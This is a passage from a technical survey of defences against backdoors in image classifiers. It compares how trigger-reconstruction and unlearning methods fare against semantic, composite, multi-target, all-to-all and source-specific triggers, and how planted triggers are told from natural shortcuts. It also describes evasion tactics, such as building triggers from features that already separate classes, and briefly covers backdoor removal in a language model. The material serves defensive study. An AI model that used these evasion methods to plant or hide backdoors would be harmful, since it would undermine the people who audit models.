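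Here the triggered image is the original photograph, so there is no mask and pattern to recover. Neural Cleanse is also unlikely to find a green tint that turns ordinary cars into green ones, because it looks for a single pattern that also makes the model classify dogs, ships and horses as "frog", and this backdoor only affects cars. The trigger need not be small either, since a car can fill most of the picture.

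Sun, Sun and colleagues trained 14 models with semantic backdoors and seven clean ones, on six datasets. The triggers included a kangaroo on grass, a T-shirt with horizontal stripes and a traffic sign against a dark background. Neural Cleanse classified 13 of the 14 backdoored models as clean. In the other, it flagged "cat", although the backdoor's target was "truck". It also flagged "cat" in both clean models trained on the same dataset, so it had almost certainly detected a natural feature of that dataset.

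Searching between pairs of classes should suit these backdoors better, because each affects only one class. K-Arm can search this way, but it missed seven of the 14 and named a wrong pair for the rest. On a dataset of everyday objects, it returned the same pair for both backdoored models and for the clean one.

The closest test of the repair itself used MOTH, which reconstructs triggers between pairs of classes and retrains the model to resist them. MOTH left the planted trigger's ASR unchanged or higher in 12 of the 14 models and lowered it by less than two points in another. It removed the backdoor in the remaining model, but clean accuracy fell by 26 points. A method that prunes sensitive neurons without reconstructing a trigger did better, removing or nearly removing the backdoor in six models.

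### Looking for the responsible neurons

SODA, the method that Sun, Sun and colleagues propose, starts from the neurons. Its first step measures how much each neuron in the last hidden layer can influence each class. It feeds clean images through the model, raises the neuron's value by one, and records the change in the average score of class c:

| E[y_c] − E[y_c | do(x = x + 1)] |

Here x is the neuron's normal value, y_c is the score for class c, and "do" means that the defender sets the value directly. The paper calls the method causal because it changes a neuron's value and observes the effect instead of looking for correlations.

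Raising the value matters because a neuron that responds to green cars may be inactive on all the defender's images, so switching it off would change nothing. When the researchers measured influence by leaving neurons out one at a time, they identified the right classes in only three of the 14 models.

Each class now has a profile of how strongly each neuron affects it. SODA correlates each profile with the average of the others and flags any class whose correlation is unusually low. One backdoored model classified an 8 on a blue background as a 3. The correlation for 3 was 0.45, compared with 0.60 to 0.74 for the other digits. SODA then looks for the affected class by checking which class's clean images score unusually high for the target, which in this model was 8's images.

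The researchers checked this approach against neurons that stood out on images with the planted trigger but not on clean ones. On average, the influence measure identified 90.3% of these neurons. It also identified 26.7% of the neurons that stood out only on clean images.

SODA's repair still uses a form of reconstruction and unlearning, but it doesn't assume a fixed formula for the trigger. It alters clean images of 8s until the model calls them 3s, without requiring a shared pattern, a mask or a small area. It then trains the model to call these images 8s again and penalises it for answering 3, changing only weights connected to the suspect neurons. An earlier method by two of the same researchers, described in *Causality-Based Neural Network Repair* (Sun and Sun, 2022), also adjusted only the neurons responsible for the bad behaviour. It cut the ASR from over 98% to under 1% on the backdoors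 they tested.

SODA identified the right pair of classes in all 14 backdoored models and flagged none of the clean ones. After repair, the planted trigger's ASR was 0% in every model, and clean accuracy had fallen by about two points on average.

Some of those zeros come from very few images, because the triggers are rare by design. For the green-car models, the published changes in ASR under other repairs are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests the test set contained only seven green cars. A trigger that worked a third of the time would still fail on all seven images about 6% of the time. The digit results appear to use more images, so they are stronger evidence. All 14 attacks also had the form SODA looks for, with one affected class and one target.

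Sun, Sun and colleagues tried to hide a backdoor from SODA by adding a training penalty that makes the last layer's activity more uniform. The backdoor escaped detection only when the penalty was so strong that clean accuracy fell below 22%, which any user would notice.

### Combinations of ordinary features

*Composite Backdoor Attack for Deep Neural Network by Mixing Existing Benign Features* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, 2020) describes a trigger that combines features that are harmless separately, such as two ordinary objects in the same picture. Across seven tasks, neither of two backdoor scanners detected any of the backdoors.

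A search would have to draw both objects of a two-part trigger into every image, which takes a large mask. If one object has no effect without the other, drawing it alone doesn't lower the loss, so gradient descent gets no signal that it should be added. This may be why unlearning had no effect on the two-part trigger in *NNoculation*.

*Watch Out! Simple Horizontal Class Backdoor Can Trivially Evade Defense* (Ma, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) shows that the problem doesn't require a large trigger. Its trigger is a small white square, the easiest kind to reconstruct, but it works only when the image also has some ordinary feature, such as rain on traffic signs or eyeglasses on faces. Neural Cleanse missed the backdoor in every run, with average anomaly indices between 1.55 and 1.72. The triggers it reconstructed didn't look like the square or appear in the same position.

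Some of the defender's images showed rain, but Neural Cleanse looks for a pattern that works on nearly all images, and the square has no effect on signs in dry weather. A search over rainy images alone might well find the square, but the defender would have to guess that rain matters.

Ma and colleagues also tested MOTH. The ASR in the table is for images with both the square and the ordinary feature. The attacker either supplied the training data or trained the model directly.

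| Images and feature | Attacker's role | ASR after MOTH | Clean accuracy after MOTH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, black paper | Supplied data | 94.7% | 99.1% |
| Digits, black paper | Trained model | 97.3% | 99.4% |
| Traffic signs, rain | Supplied data | 91.6% | 90.2% |
| Traffic signs, rain | Trained model | 0% | 47.4% |
| Faces, eyeglasses | Supplied data | 50.9% | 84.8% |
| Faces, eyeglasses | Trained model | 48.6% | 85.2% |

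The only repair that completely removed the backdoor also cut the traffic-sign model's accuracy by about half. On faces, the repair halved the ASR but lowered accuracy by 11 or 12 points. NAD, which fine-tunes without a reconstructed trigger, left an ASR of more than 91% on traffic signs even with the full set of clean training images.

Ma and colleagues disagree with Lin and colleagues about how hard composite triggers are to detect. They report that newer defences can find them, because a composite trigger still works on every image of an affected class once both parts are present. Even if they are right about detection, this doesn't show that unlearning what the search finds would disable the composite trigger.

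## What if there are several triggers or several target classes?

Neural Cleanse returns one trigger per class, flags a class only if most other classes look clean, and requires the trigger to work on images from all the other classes. An attacker can violate the assumption behind each of these steps by planting more triggers or labeling the poisoned images differently, even if every trigger is a small white square.

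### Several triggers for one class

If several triggers share a target class, unlearning the one the search returns may leave the others working. Wang and colleagues tested this on traffic signs with nine white 4 × 4 squares, all aimed at the same class. They put one square in each corner, one along each edge and one in the centre, and each had an ASR above 90%.

One round of search and unlearning found and disabled only one square. Wang and colleagues repeated both steps on the repaired model, and after three rounds the ASR of all nine squares was below 5%. This also worked on the other datasets, where the highest remaining ASR was below 1% for digits, 5% for YouTube Face and 4% for PubFig.

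Since nine triggers took only three rounds, the later rounds must have disabled several squares at once. The squares differ only in position, and a convolutional network applies the same filters across the whole image, so it probably uses much of the same computation to send all nine to the target class. Each round could therefore weaken every trigger, but a weakened trigger keeps its high ASR until its gain drops below the amount needed to flip an image. Triggers that look less alike may take more rounds, although in *NNoculation* one repair nearly removed three different face triggers that shared a target.

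Wang and colleagues knew that three rounds were enough because they could test all nine planted triggers. A defender who doesn't know how many triggers there are could repeat the process until the class's anomaly index falls below 2. But the defender will stop too early if the search can't find the kind of trigger that remains. The index may also never fall below 2, because new searches can keep finding alternative triggers that nobody planted, as Abad and colleagues found with their own search method. The defender can at least measure how much each extra round reduces clean accuracy.

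### Ten kinds of trigger in one model

In *Shortcuts Everywhere and Nowhere*, Li, He and colleagues (2024) planted ten different triggers in the same CIFAR-10 model, each in its own 1% of the training images. The triggers included a BadNets pattern, a single changed pixel, Blended, SIG, WaNet and an Input-Aware trigger.

The triggers hardly interfered with each other, and combining them barely lowered clean accuracy. In a ResNet-18 with all ten triggers and one target class, the average ASR was 97.95%, compared with 97.96% when each was in a separate model. Clean accuracy was 92.9%, compared with an average of 93.1% for the separate models.

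The researchers then gave the defender 500 clean images and tried five repairs, none of which reconstructs a trigger. Fine-pruning removes neurons that matter little for ordinary images and then fine-tunes the model, ANP prunes neurons that are sensitive to small changes in their weights, and ABM uses interactions between triggers. The table shows the average ASR of the ten planted triggers for three ways of labelling the poisoned images. The last column uses random target classes, and its high ASRs suggest that the researchers drew one class per trigger, not a new one for each image.

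| Repair | One shared target class | All-to-all | Random target classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.2% | 82.5% | 88.3% |
| Fine-tuning | 79.9% | 70.3% | 86.3% |
| Fine-pruning | 65.1% | 64.3% | 80.1% |
| NAD | 30.8% | 53.5% | 62.9% |
| ANP | 9.7% | 67.5% | 79.1% |
| ABM | 23.7% | 49.3% | 68.1% |

The averages hide large differences between triggers, which matter because an attacker who planted all ten needs only one to survive. When the triggers shared a target, attack success after ANP was 0% for the single-pixel trigger but 43% for SIG. After fine-tuning, it was 28% for the BadNets pattern and 99% for Blended.

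It is less clear that the number of triggers caused these failures, because Li, He and colleagues didn't run the same repairs on single-trigger models. *BAN* allows a rough comparison. When WaNet or Input-Aware was the only trigger, fine-tuning on clean images cut its ASR to 1.1% or 0.5%. In the ten-trigger model, fine-tuning left them at 95.3% and 97.6%. That is a huge gap, but the defender in *BAN* had five times as many clean images, and the two papers may have trained the backdoors differently. (The *BAN* figures also strengthen the suspicion that fine-tuning, not the reconstructed trigger, accounted for much of Neural Cleanse's success against these two attacks.)

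Neural Cleanse often detected that a model had a backdoor when the ten triggers shared a target, but it did much worse with the other two labellings and couldn't identify the target classes. Li, He and colleagues did not test unlearning the triggers it returned.

Another of their experiments suggests that unlearning one trigger might weaken some of the others. They planted the triggers one after another, training for ten epochs on each. The BadNets pattern's ASR had dropped to 45% by the time they planted the Input-Aware trigger, and training on the new trigger brought it back to 100%. Triggers that strengthen each other probably share features, in which case unlearning one should also weaken the other.

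*Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) found that, in the language model Llama 3.1 8B, training that targeted one known backdoor also removed others. As the share of training data containing the targeted trigger rose, this effect grew quickly and then levelled off. The paper proposes that defenders plant their own backdoor and remove it, in the hope of also removing any that an attacker left.

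### A separate trigger for each of many classes

An attacker can also plant several triggers, each with a different target class. Each target class then has a trigger for the search to find, but the outlier test may no longer flag the right classes, because it assumes that most classes are clean.

Suppose seven of ten classes have backdoors and their reconstructed triggers have norms of about 12, while the three clean classes have norms of about 60. The median is then about 12, so the backdoored classes look normal. The clean classes are outliers, but Neural Cleanse ignores norms above the median, so it flags nothing.

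The test can fail well before half the classes have backdoors. Wang and colleagues found that it became unreliable on traffic signs once more than eight of the 43 classes were targets. The limits for the other datasets were three of ten classes for digits, 24 of 65 for PubFig and 375 of 1,283 for YouTube Face. Each additional small norm tends to lower the median and increase the typical distance from it, and both changes lower the anomaly index.

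The search still found a trigger resembling the planted one for every target class, and these triggers were all smaller than the ones it found for clean classes. A cautious defender could therefore skip the outlier test and unlearn the candidate trigger for every class. Wang and colleagues did this on a traffic-sign model with a backdoor for each of its 43 classes, and the average attack success rate fell to 2.83%.

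That average could hide a failure, since it would be about the same if one trigger had an ASR of 100% and the other 42 averaged about 0.5%. It also comes from a model in which every candidate corresponded to a real backdoor. If only ten of the 43 candidates were backdoors, the defender would also unlearn 33 natural patterns, which may harm clean accuracy more.

Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2021) ran a harder test in *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient*, using seven triggers, each with its own target class. The triggers included a white square, Blended and both Trojan Attack patterns. On CIFAR-10, where seven of the ten classes were targets, Neural Cleanse detected no triggers. TABOR detected some, but its repair left an average ASR of 40.7%, with individual triggers ranging from 6.5% to 89.7%.

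On traffic signs, the same seven triggers targeted only seven of the 43 classes, just within the limit that Wang and colleagues found. The Neural Cleanse repair cut the average ASR from 99.4% to 10.9%. But the Blended trigger still had an ASR of 46.9%, and clean accuracy fell from 97.2% to 68.7%, so a repair can be unusable even when it finds most of the target classes.

On YouTube Face, the triggers' average ASR began to drop once more than about 16% of the classes were targets, whereas the outlier test kept working up to 29%. An attacker who targeted enough classes to evade the test would therefore have had to accept weaker backdoors. The other three models had enough capacity for a trigger for every class.

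### No pattern for a single target

An all-to-all attack may use a single trigger that, for example, makes a ten-class digit model classify each digit as the next one up. When the target is 4, the search looks for a pattern that makes the model classify 99% of the clean images as 4s. The planted trigger does this only for 3s, which make up about a ninth of the images of other digits. It likewise doesn't meet this criterion for any other target, so the search is not driven towards it for any class, even though it works on almost every image.

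A defender can instead search for each pair of source and target classes separately. For the pair "3 to 4", the search uses only pictures of 3s, so the planted trigger is a good solution again. With N classes, this takes N × (N − 1) searches instead of N:

| Classes | Searches by target | Searches by source and target |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 90 |
| 43 | 43 | 1,806 |
| 1,283 | 1,283 | 1,644,806 |

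Wang and colleagues measured 14.6 seconds per search on YouTube Face. At that rate, the last figure comes to about 278 days on one graphics card, compared with 5.2 hours for the ordinary search. They suggest a divide-and-conquer algorithm could reduce the extra computation from a factor of N to log N, but leave this for future work.

The pairwise search takes a lot of computation, but it suits all-to-all attacks. Ten of the 90 pairs in the digit model have a backdoor, and with N classes the share is 1/(N − 1), so most pairs are clean and an outlier test can compare the backdoored pairs with them. FeatureRE, which looks for a fixed pattern among a network's features, can search this way. Wang, Mei and colleagues report that it flagged nine of ten all-to-all models on CIFAR-10 and one of ten clean ones. They didn't report a repair for this attack. Unlearning would need stamped images from every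 class, since stamped 3s train the model only not to turn a 3 into a 4.

### Searching for any wrong answer

A cheaper solution is to drop the target class from the search. An all-to-all trigger doesn't send all images to one class, but it does make the model misclassify all of them. I-BAU, the repair that Zeng, Chen and colleagues propose, looks for a change δ with that effect and trains the model to resist it:

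min over θ, max over ‖δ‖ ≤ C, of (1/n) Σ L(f(xᵢ + δ), yᵢ)

Here θ is the model's weights, yᵢ is the correct label of the clean image xᵢ, and C limits the size of the change δ. The inner step looks for a single δ, shared by all n images, that maximizes the loss for the correct labels. The outer step adjusts the weights to reduce that loss. Each weight update also accounts for how the worst δ would change with the weights. The method needs only one search per round, however many classes the model has.

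BTI-DBF, which separates out ordinary features before it searches, doesn't need a target class either. The table compares searches with and without a target class on all-to-all attacks, using results from Zeng, Chen and colleagues for BadNets and from *BAN* for the other triggers. All figures are the planted trigger's ASR.

| Trigger and dataset | Before repair | Repair with a target class | Repair without a target class | Fine-tuning on clean images |
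|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, CIFAR-10 | 85.0% | 82.9% (Neural Cleanse) | 10.5% (I-BAU) | Not tested |
| BadNets, GTSRB | 95.4% | 47.1% (TABOR) | 0.04% (I-BAU) | Not tested |
| WaNet, CIFAR-10 | 91.9% | 92.0% (FeatureRE) | 1.7% (BTI-DBF) | 18.0% |
| Input-Aware, CIFAR-10 | 90.6% | 91.2% (FeatureRE) | 3.7% (BTI-DBF) | 3.7% |
| BppAttack, CIFAR-10 | 84.7% | 83.9% (FeatureRE) | 2.1% (BTI-DBF) | 1.6% |

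The lower starting figures don't mean that these backdoors are weak. In an all-to-all attack, the model has to recognise a 3 before it can label it a 4, so the ASR can hardly exceed clean accuracy, which was 86.4% in the first row.

The last three rows are weak evidence for searching without a target. Fine-tuning on clean images did as well as BTI-DBF on two triggers, and BTI-DBF was clearly better only on WaNet. FeatureRE's failure isn't surprising, because *BAN* set it to look for a single target class, and FeatureRE flips neurons instead of retraining the model.

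The BadNets rows are more informative because that trigger is harder to remove by fine-tuning. Fine-pruning, which includes some fine-tuning, left attack success rates of about 66% and 67%. On CIFAR-10, Neural Cleanse had almost no effect and TABOR detected no trigger, as expected if no single-target pattern matches the backdoor. TABOR's partial success on traffic signs is harder to explain.

The backdoor probably still had some effect after I-BAU, even though the 10.5% attack success rate on CIFAR-10 is close to chance for a ten-class model. An attack succeeds only if the model assigns the image to the class after its own. I-BAU left clean accuracy at 80.3%, so the model misclassified about 20% of clean images. If those mistakes were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, only about 2% of images would be assigned to the next class.

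NAD cut the same trigger's success rate to 2.3%, but clean accuracy fell to 75.7%. On CIFAR-10, Zeng, Chen and colleagues stopped I-BAU when its accuracy fell to about that of the most effective rival, so the result depends partly on where they stopped. On traffic signs, they ran it for 100 rounds, and clean accuracy ended at 99.1%, slightly higher than before the repair.

### Triggers that work on only some classes

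A source-specific trigger has one target class but works only on images from one or a few source classes. For example, it might turn 3s into 4s and leave every other digit unaffected. The ordinary search for a pattern that turns images into 4s misses this trigger, as it does an all-to-all trigger, because the planted pattern doesn't turn most of the images into 4s. Searching for a pattern that causes any wrong answer doesn't solve the problem, since the trigger leaves most images correctly classified.

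A pairwise search can find such a trigger, but only one of the 90 pairs in the digit model contains it. *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) introduces K-Arm, a method that reduces the total computing time by dividing it unevenly between the pairs. K-Arm first uses clean images to screen out unlikely pairs, keeping a pair only if the target class scores among the top 25% of classes for at least 90% of the source class's images. The reasoning is that poisoning also teaches the model to associate the source class's ordinary features with the target.

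K-Arm then searches briefly for a trigger for each remaining pair and keeps returning to the pair whose trigger is smallest or shrinking fastest. It picks a pair at random 30% of the time, so a slow start doesn't rule out the right one. In a sample of backdoored models, the true target had the smallest trigger in only 60–70% of cases after the first brief pass, but in about 90% by the end. Neural Cleanse's shortcut of finishing only the searches that look promising early can therefore discard the right class.

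On ImageNet models with 1,000 classes and source-specific backdoors, exhaustive pairwise search took two weeks per model, while K-Arm took a little over an hour. With an added check to rule out natural features, K-Arm correctly classified all six backdoored models and all seven clean ones. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* puts K-Arm's savings at 62–99% compared with methods that reconstruct a trigger for every class.

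An attacker can interfere with the screening step by training the model to give the target class low scores on clean images. When Shen and colleagues tried this on ten CIFAR-10 models, detection fell from 100% to 70%, but clean accuracy also fell from 80% to 71%.

These results all concern detection, and there is little evidence on repair. Wang and colleagues planted a backdoor for one pair of digits and report that both the pairwise search and the repair succeeded, but they give no figures. MOTH's pairwise repair mostly failed against semantic triggers, but those are hard to reconstruct even when the defender knows the right pair.

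Newer attacks restrict the source class and use a trigger that varies between images. Neural Cleanse flagged none of the models that *BAN* tested with such an attack. It also flagged none of the ResNet-18 models with an ordinary Input-Aware trigger, so the varying trigger alone could explain the result.

Even a complete pairwise search assumes that the trigger works on nearly every image of the source class. The white square used by Ma and colleagues doesn't, because they made its effect depend on rain or eyeglasses.

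## How can a planted trigger be told from a natural shortcut?

Searching every ordered pair of classes in a ten-class model produces 90 candidate triggers, and usually most of them are unrelated to a backdoor. These are natural triggers, patterns that make even an unpoisoned model assign images to one class. Some are as small as a planted trigger, so a defender can't tell the two apart by size alone.

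### Where natural triggers come from

A classifier has to respond to the features that set one class apart from another, so pasting those features into a picture can change the label it gives. *EX-RAY* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from an ordinary, downloaded ImageNet model. The trigger is a 25 × 25 patch that looks like the eyes and beak of a junco, a small bird. The model labelled 78% of hummingbird pictures as juncos when they had this patch in the corner.

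The more alike two classes are, the smaller the change needed to make a model mistake one for the other. One clean model from the TrojAI programme was trained on two invented traffic signs, both blue octagons, that differ only in the small symbol at the centre. The reconstructed trigger for this pair resembles the target sign's symbol. Neural Cleanse flagged the model as backdoored, and so did ABS, a scanner that stimulates individual neurons to find a likely target class and then reconstructs a trigger for it.

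Other natural triggers come from accidental patterns in the training data. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, found that adding the word "tomatoes" to film reviews changed a classifier's output from positive to negative 90% of the time. The word has no bearing on a film's quality, so the classifier had presumably learned the association from its training reviews.

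To test whether natural shortcuts come from the training data, Tao and colleagues constructed triggers that worked on three CIFAR-10 classifiers and tried them on five others with different architectures. Most of the triggers sent over 70% of images to the target class, and the weakest sent about half, compared with 10% by chance. The networks had little in common except their training images. However, the test covered only one target class and one source-target pair. Under CIFAR-10's standard numbering, these are "cat" and "dog to cat", and few pairs in the dataset look more alike.

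Sometimes the search itself produces a false trigger. *Isolate Trigger* warns that it can recover features of the source images. It can also overfit, returning a pattern that works on little besides the few images it was given. When the TrojAI organisers cut the number of clean images from 10–20 to 2–5, ABS flagged 355 of 504 clean models. Testing each candidate on images not used in the search would rule out many of these false alarms, if the defender has any left.

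### How common they are

Tao and colleagues scanned 56 normally trained models, 40 of them image classifiers, and found 315 natural triggers, with at least one in every model. They counted a trigger only if it was no larger than the planted trigger of the attack it imitated. In one ImageNet model, a patch covering 0.9% of the image caused 94% of the validation images to be classified as a single class. Neural Cleanse found only 24 of the natural triggers and the best existing scanner found 65, all of them patches.

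Their own search can cover many forms of trigger, including warps and patterns that vary with the image. The table shows how well the best natural trigger of each form worked, averaged over 20 clean CIFAR-10 models.

| Form of trigger | Attack success rate in clean models |
|---|---|
| Half of another picture (composite) | 99.95% |
| Faint noise, as in ISSBA | 95.5% |
| Patch | 88.3% |
| Blended | 86.4% |
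| Stripes, as in SIG | 68.7% |
| Input-Aware | 57.7% |
| Warp, as in WaNet | 31.5% |

The first row means little, because "airplane" is a reasonable label for a picture that is half airplane. The last row is more useful because it suggests that a trigger's form should affect how suspicious we are of it. Every one of these clean models had a small patch that sent at least 75% of images to one class, so finding such a patch is weak evidence of an attack. A warp with the same effect is much stronger evidence.

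Natural triggers also seem to be more fragile. STRIP, a filter for incoming images, blends each input with clean pictures and rejects it if the predicted class hardly changes, as tends to happen with a planted trigger. When tested against natural patches that worked on all classes, STRIP let through at least 20% of triggered images for 17 of 20 ImageNet models. Tao and colleagues explain that natural triggers consist of ordinary features, which get lost among those of the other pictures. They count this as a failure of the filter, but a defender could also use blending as a test, which they didn't try, and treat a candidate trigger that survives it as more likely to be planted.

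### Comparing features with EX-RAY

EX-RAY compares the features through which a trigger changes the model's prediction with the features that normally distinguish the two classes. If a trigger makes the model label a hummingbird as a junco, the two sets of features should match for a natural trigger but differ for a planted one, such as a white square.

Measuring how close triggered images come to the target class inside the network isn't enough to tell a planted trigger from a natural one, because many of the features compared play no part in distinguishing the target class from the images' original class. Liu and colleagues measured a distance of 0.59 for a backdoored model and 0.74 for a clean one with a natural trigger, when one would expect the opposite.

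EX-RAY therefore looks for the smallest set of features that does. It splits the network into A, which turns an image into features, and B, which turns features into a class. For an image v of the source class and an image w of the target class, it searches for the smallest mask M that satisfies

B((1 − M)·A(v) + M·A(w)) = target class

B((1 − M)·A(w) + M·A(v)) = source class

Swapping the masked features turns each image into the other's class. The second condition matters because some triggers work by hiding features of the source class instead of adding features of the target. In one test, dropping this condition cut the number of backdoored models that EX-RAY correctly kept from 198 to 157, without reducing false alarms.

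The defender computes two masks. M₁ separates ordinary images of the two classes, and M₂ separates source images with the candidate trigger from the same images without it. EX-RAY calls the trigger natural if

Σ min(M₁, M₂) > β · min(Σ M₁, Σ M₂)

With the default β of 0.8, the overlap must exceed 80% of the smaller mask. The optimisation can return different masks for much the same features, so EX-RAY also classifies a trigger as natural if each mask flips more than 80% of images when used in place of the other.

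The table shows how many models each scanner flagged before and after EX-RAY discarded the triggers it classified as natural. The trigger in the backdoored TrojAI models is a coloured polygon.

| Scanner and test set | Backdoored models flagged | After EX-RAY | Clean models flagged | After EX-RAY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABS, TrojAI round 2 | 254 of 276 | 198 | 218 of 552 | 19 |
| ABS, TrojAI round 3 | 235 of 252 | 200 | 208 of 504 | 46 |
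| ABS, TrojAI round 4 | 137 of 143 | 105 | 355 of 504 | 53 |
| ABS, ImageNet | 7 of 7 | 7 | 7 of 17 | 0 |
| Neural Cleanse, TrojAI round 2 | 180 of 252 | 127 | 332 of 552 | 73 |

On its own, Neural Cleanse barely distinguished backdoored models from clean ones here, flagging 71% of the backdoored models and 60% of the clean ones. EX-RAY removed 78% of its false alarms but also 29% of its correct detections. That trade is reasonable for deciding which models to reject but worse for planning a repair, because acting on a false alarm lowers accuracy only a little, while a planted trigger dismissed as natural keeps working at full strength.

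Liu and colleagues describe one such dismissal, in which one of the two signs had a red border, the other had a white border, and the attacker's trigger happened to be a red polygon. EX-RAY classified the trigger as natural because redness already separated the two classes. An attacker could cause this error deliberately by building the trigger from a feature that already separates the classes.

An attacker can also train the model so that its internal activations for triggered images resemble those for the target class. When Liu and colleagues tried this, catching the backdoored model required wrongly flagging 20% of clean models at moderate attack strengths and 65% at the highest usable strength. At that strength, the attack also cut the backdoored model's accuracy on clean images from 89% to 82%.

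EX-RAY is more clearly useful for large triggers, such as composite ones, because a search that allows large patterns will find an apparent trigger in almost any model. With a limit of 600 pixels on CIFAR-10, ABS flagged all five models with composite backdoors and all 20 clean models. EX-RAY still flagged the five but cleared 16 of the clean models. One reconstructed trigger for the class "bird" contained car wheels, which have little in common with birds but are part of the planted combination of a car and an airplane.

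### Comparing with a clean copy

A more direct test is to try the reconstructed trigger on a model known to be clean. *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* describes a case where this prevented a mistake. The backdoor made a CLIP model classify images with SIG stripes as "banana". The search method, DECREE, looks for a small pattern that gives all images similar feature vectors, so it doesn't need a target class. The researchers found the target by putting the reconstructed pattern on images and checking which class the model chose.

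The output was consistently "television". But the original, unpoisoned CLIP also output "television" for every image with that pattern, so the pattern was a natural trigger and the defender would have named the wrong target.

The researchers then compared the two models' scores for each class on images with the pattern. The scores for "banana" had shifted most. So the pattern was affecting the backdoor, but too weakly for "banana" to overtake "television". They report that this comparison also identified the right target in their other CLIP experiments.

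The repair uses the pattern and the known target caption. It fine-tunes the model to link the two, then subtracts a multiple of the resulting weight change from the original weights. All attack success rates (ASRs) in the table are for the planted stripes.

| Repair | Planted trigger's ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.0% | 61.4% |
| Using the planted trigger | 0.4% | 59.0% |
| Using the reconstructed trigger, with "banana" as target | 5.4% | 55.4% |
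| Ordinary fine-tuning on clean images | 10.3% | 51.5% |
| RoCLIP, a defence that also fine-tunes on clean images | 4.3% | 52.6% |

The reconstructed trigger mainly helped to preserve accuracy, since RoCLIP reached a slightly lower attack success rate without one. The researchers don't report a repair with "television" as the target. Such a repair would have subtracted a link that the clean model also has, and there is little reason to expect that to disable the "banana" backdoor.

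This test needs a clean copy of the model, preferably the one the attacker started from. CLIP's original weights are public, but someone who paid a company to train a classifier, or who downloaded a model of unknown origin, has no such copy. A separately trained model is a weaker substitute because its scores will differ from the suspect model's for many reasons besides the backdoor.

A clean copy of the model also helps in judging a pattern's size. On the smaller of two CLIP models, DECREE's pattern had a mask norm of 22,186 when the model was clean, 3,187 with a BadNets backdoor and 13,896 with WaNet. The researchers describe the backdoored figures as an order of magnitude smaller, but WaNet's is only 37% below the clean one. Without the clean figure, 13,896 would be hard to interpret, especially since the larger CLIP model gave 45,272 when clean.

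### Removing the class's own features first

In *UMA* (unlearning-based model ablation), Zhao, Li and Chen (2024) try to remove the class features that natural triggers rely on. For each class, they train a temporary copy of the suspect model to stop recognising that class, then search the copy for a trigger. A copy that no longer recognises juncos shouldn't respond to a patch showing a junco's beak, but it should still respond to a white square planted as a trigger.

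The hard part is to remove the class without damaging the backdoor, which leads to the same output. For class k, the copy minimises

Σ |s′ₖ(x) − lₖ| + Σ L(f′(x), y) + c Σ ‖s′(x) − s(x)‖

The first sum runs over images of class k and the other two over images of all other classes. Here s and s′ are the class scores from the original model and the copy, f′ is the copy's prediction, and c is a weight. The target lₖ is the original model's average score for class k on images of other classes. The first term lowers the score for real juncos to about that level and no further, because pushing it lower could also damage the backdoor. The other two terms keep the copy's behaviour on the remaining classes close to the original's. Zhao and colleagues also freeze the first 40–50% of the layers.

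Some class features survive the first test, so the method adds a second. The defender trains a rough clean model from scratch on their own clean data and tries each reconstructed trigger on it. Training this model takes less than 5% of the original training time. If a trigger sends 30% or more of the images to the suspected class, the defender discards it as natural. The rough model substitutes for the missing clean copy, and the test relies on Tao and colleagues' finding that natural triggers tend to transfer between models.

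Zhao and colleagues tested five attacks on CIFAR-10, with 50 backdoored and 50 clean models for each attack, and repeated the tests with parts of the method left out. The table gives the averages.

| Version | Clean models wrongly flagged | Backdoored models missed |
|---|---|---|
| Search only | 24.0% | 45.2% |
| Class features removed before the search | 24.0% | 7.6% |
| Class features removed, then transfer test | 6.4% | 14.8% |

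Removing the class's features made the planted backdoors much easier to find but didn't reduce false alarms, while using a clean comparison model did reduce them. Removing the features may matter more to a defender planning a repair, because it makes the search less likely to return a natural trigger when a planted one exists.

The transfer test also raised the share of composite backdoors missed from 4% to 28%, probably because triggers that contain ordinary objects work on other models too. Zhao and colleagues didn't test any clean-label attacks, but attacks such as Narcissus should be even harder to detect, because both steps count the target class's own features as natural.

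Zhao and colleagues also used 1,000 models from a 2022 competition, half of them with backdoors that the organisers had trained to stay close to a clean model. UMA classified 86.6% of the models correctly, compared with an average of 67.4% for Neural Cleanse. ABS with EX-RAY did no better than guessing, because it missed nearly every backdoor. Zhao and colleagues think these backdoors are spread over many neurons, while ABS looks for a few that stand out. EX-RAY only checks triggers that the scanner has already found, so it can't help when the scanner misses the planted one.

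None of these tests included a repair. UMA's trigger comes from an altered copy of the model, so the defender should check that it also works on the original model before unlearning it.

### When unlearning a natural trigger is harmless

Neural Cleanse falsely flagged 23 classes on YouTube Face and one on Trojan Square. Wang and colleagues don't regard this as a problem, because patching those classes lowers clean accuracy by less than 1%. They also argue that the classes really are easier to attack, so the warning is useful. Both points are fair, but the mistakes were harmless only because Neural Cleanse had also flagged the true target.

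Unlearning natural triggers can be worthwhile even in a clean model. Tao and colleagues retrained a CIFAR-10 classifier with MOTH's procedure, generating new patch triggers as training went on. When they searched the model again, the best patch worked on 27% of images, down from 95%. Clean accuracy fell from 93.1% to 91.0%. The benefit was mostly limited to similar triggers. A natural trigger that changes the picture's style still worked on 73% of images, and composite triggers still worked on all of them. Fine-pruning, ANP and NAD, which are meant for planted backdoors, hardly removed natural triggers.

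Unlearning a trigger harms the model more when the trigger consists of features the model needs. Liu and colleagues compared planted triggers with natural shortcuts by unlearning triggers in five backdoored and five clean CIFAR-10 models. They measured success by the size of the smallest trigger that a new search could find, since a larger trigger is harder to use unnoticed.

| Trigger unlearned | Smallest trigger, before and after | Clean accuracy, before and after |
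|---|---|---|
| Planted, average of five models | 19 → 97 | 86.4% → 85.4% |
| Natural, average of five models | 25.8 → 60.2 | 88.7% → 85.9% |
| Planted, one model in detail | 21 → 106 | – |
| Natural, one model in detail | 24 → 59 | – |

The natural trigger in the last row links classes 3 and 5, which are cat and dog in the standard numbering. After unlearning, this pair still had one of the smallest triggers in the model. A classifier can learn to ignore a white square completely, but it can't ignore all the features that make an image look like a dog.

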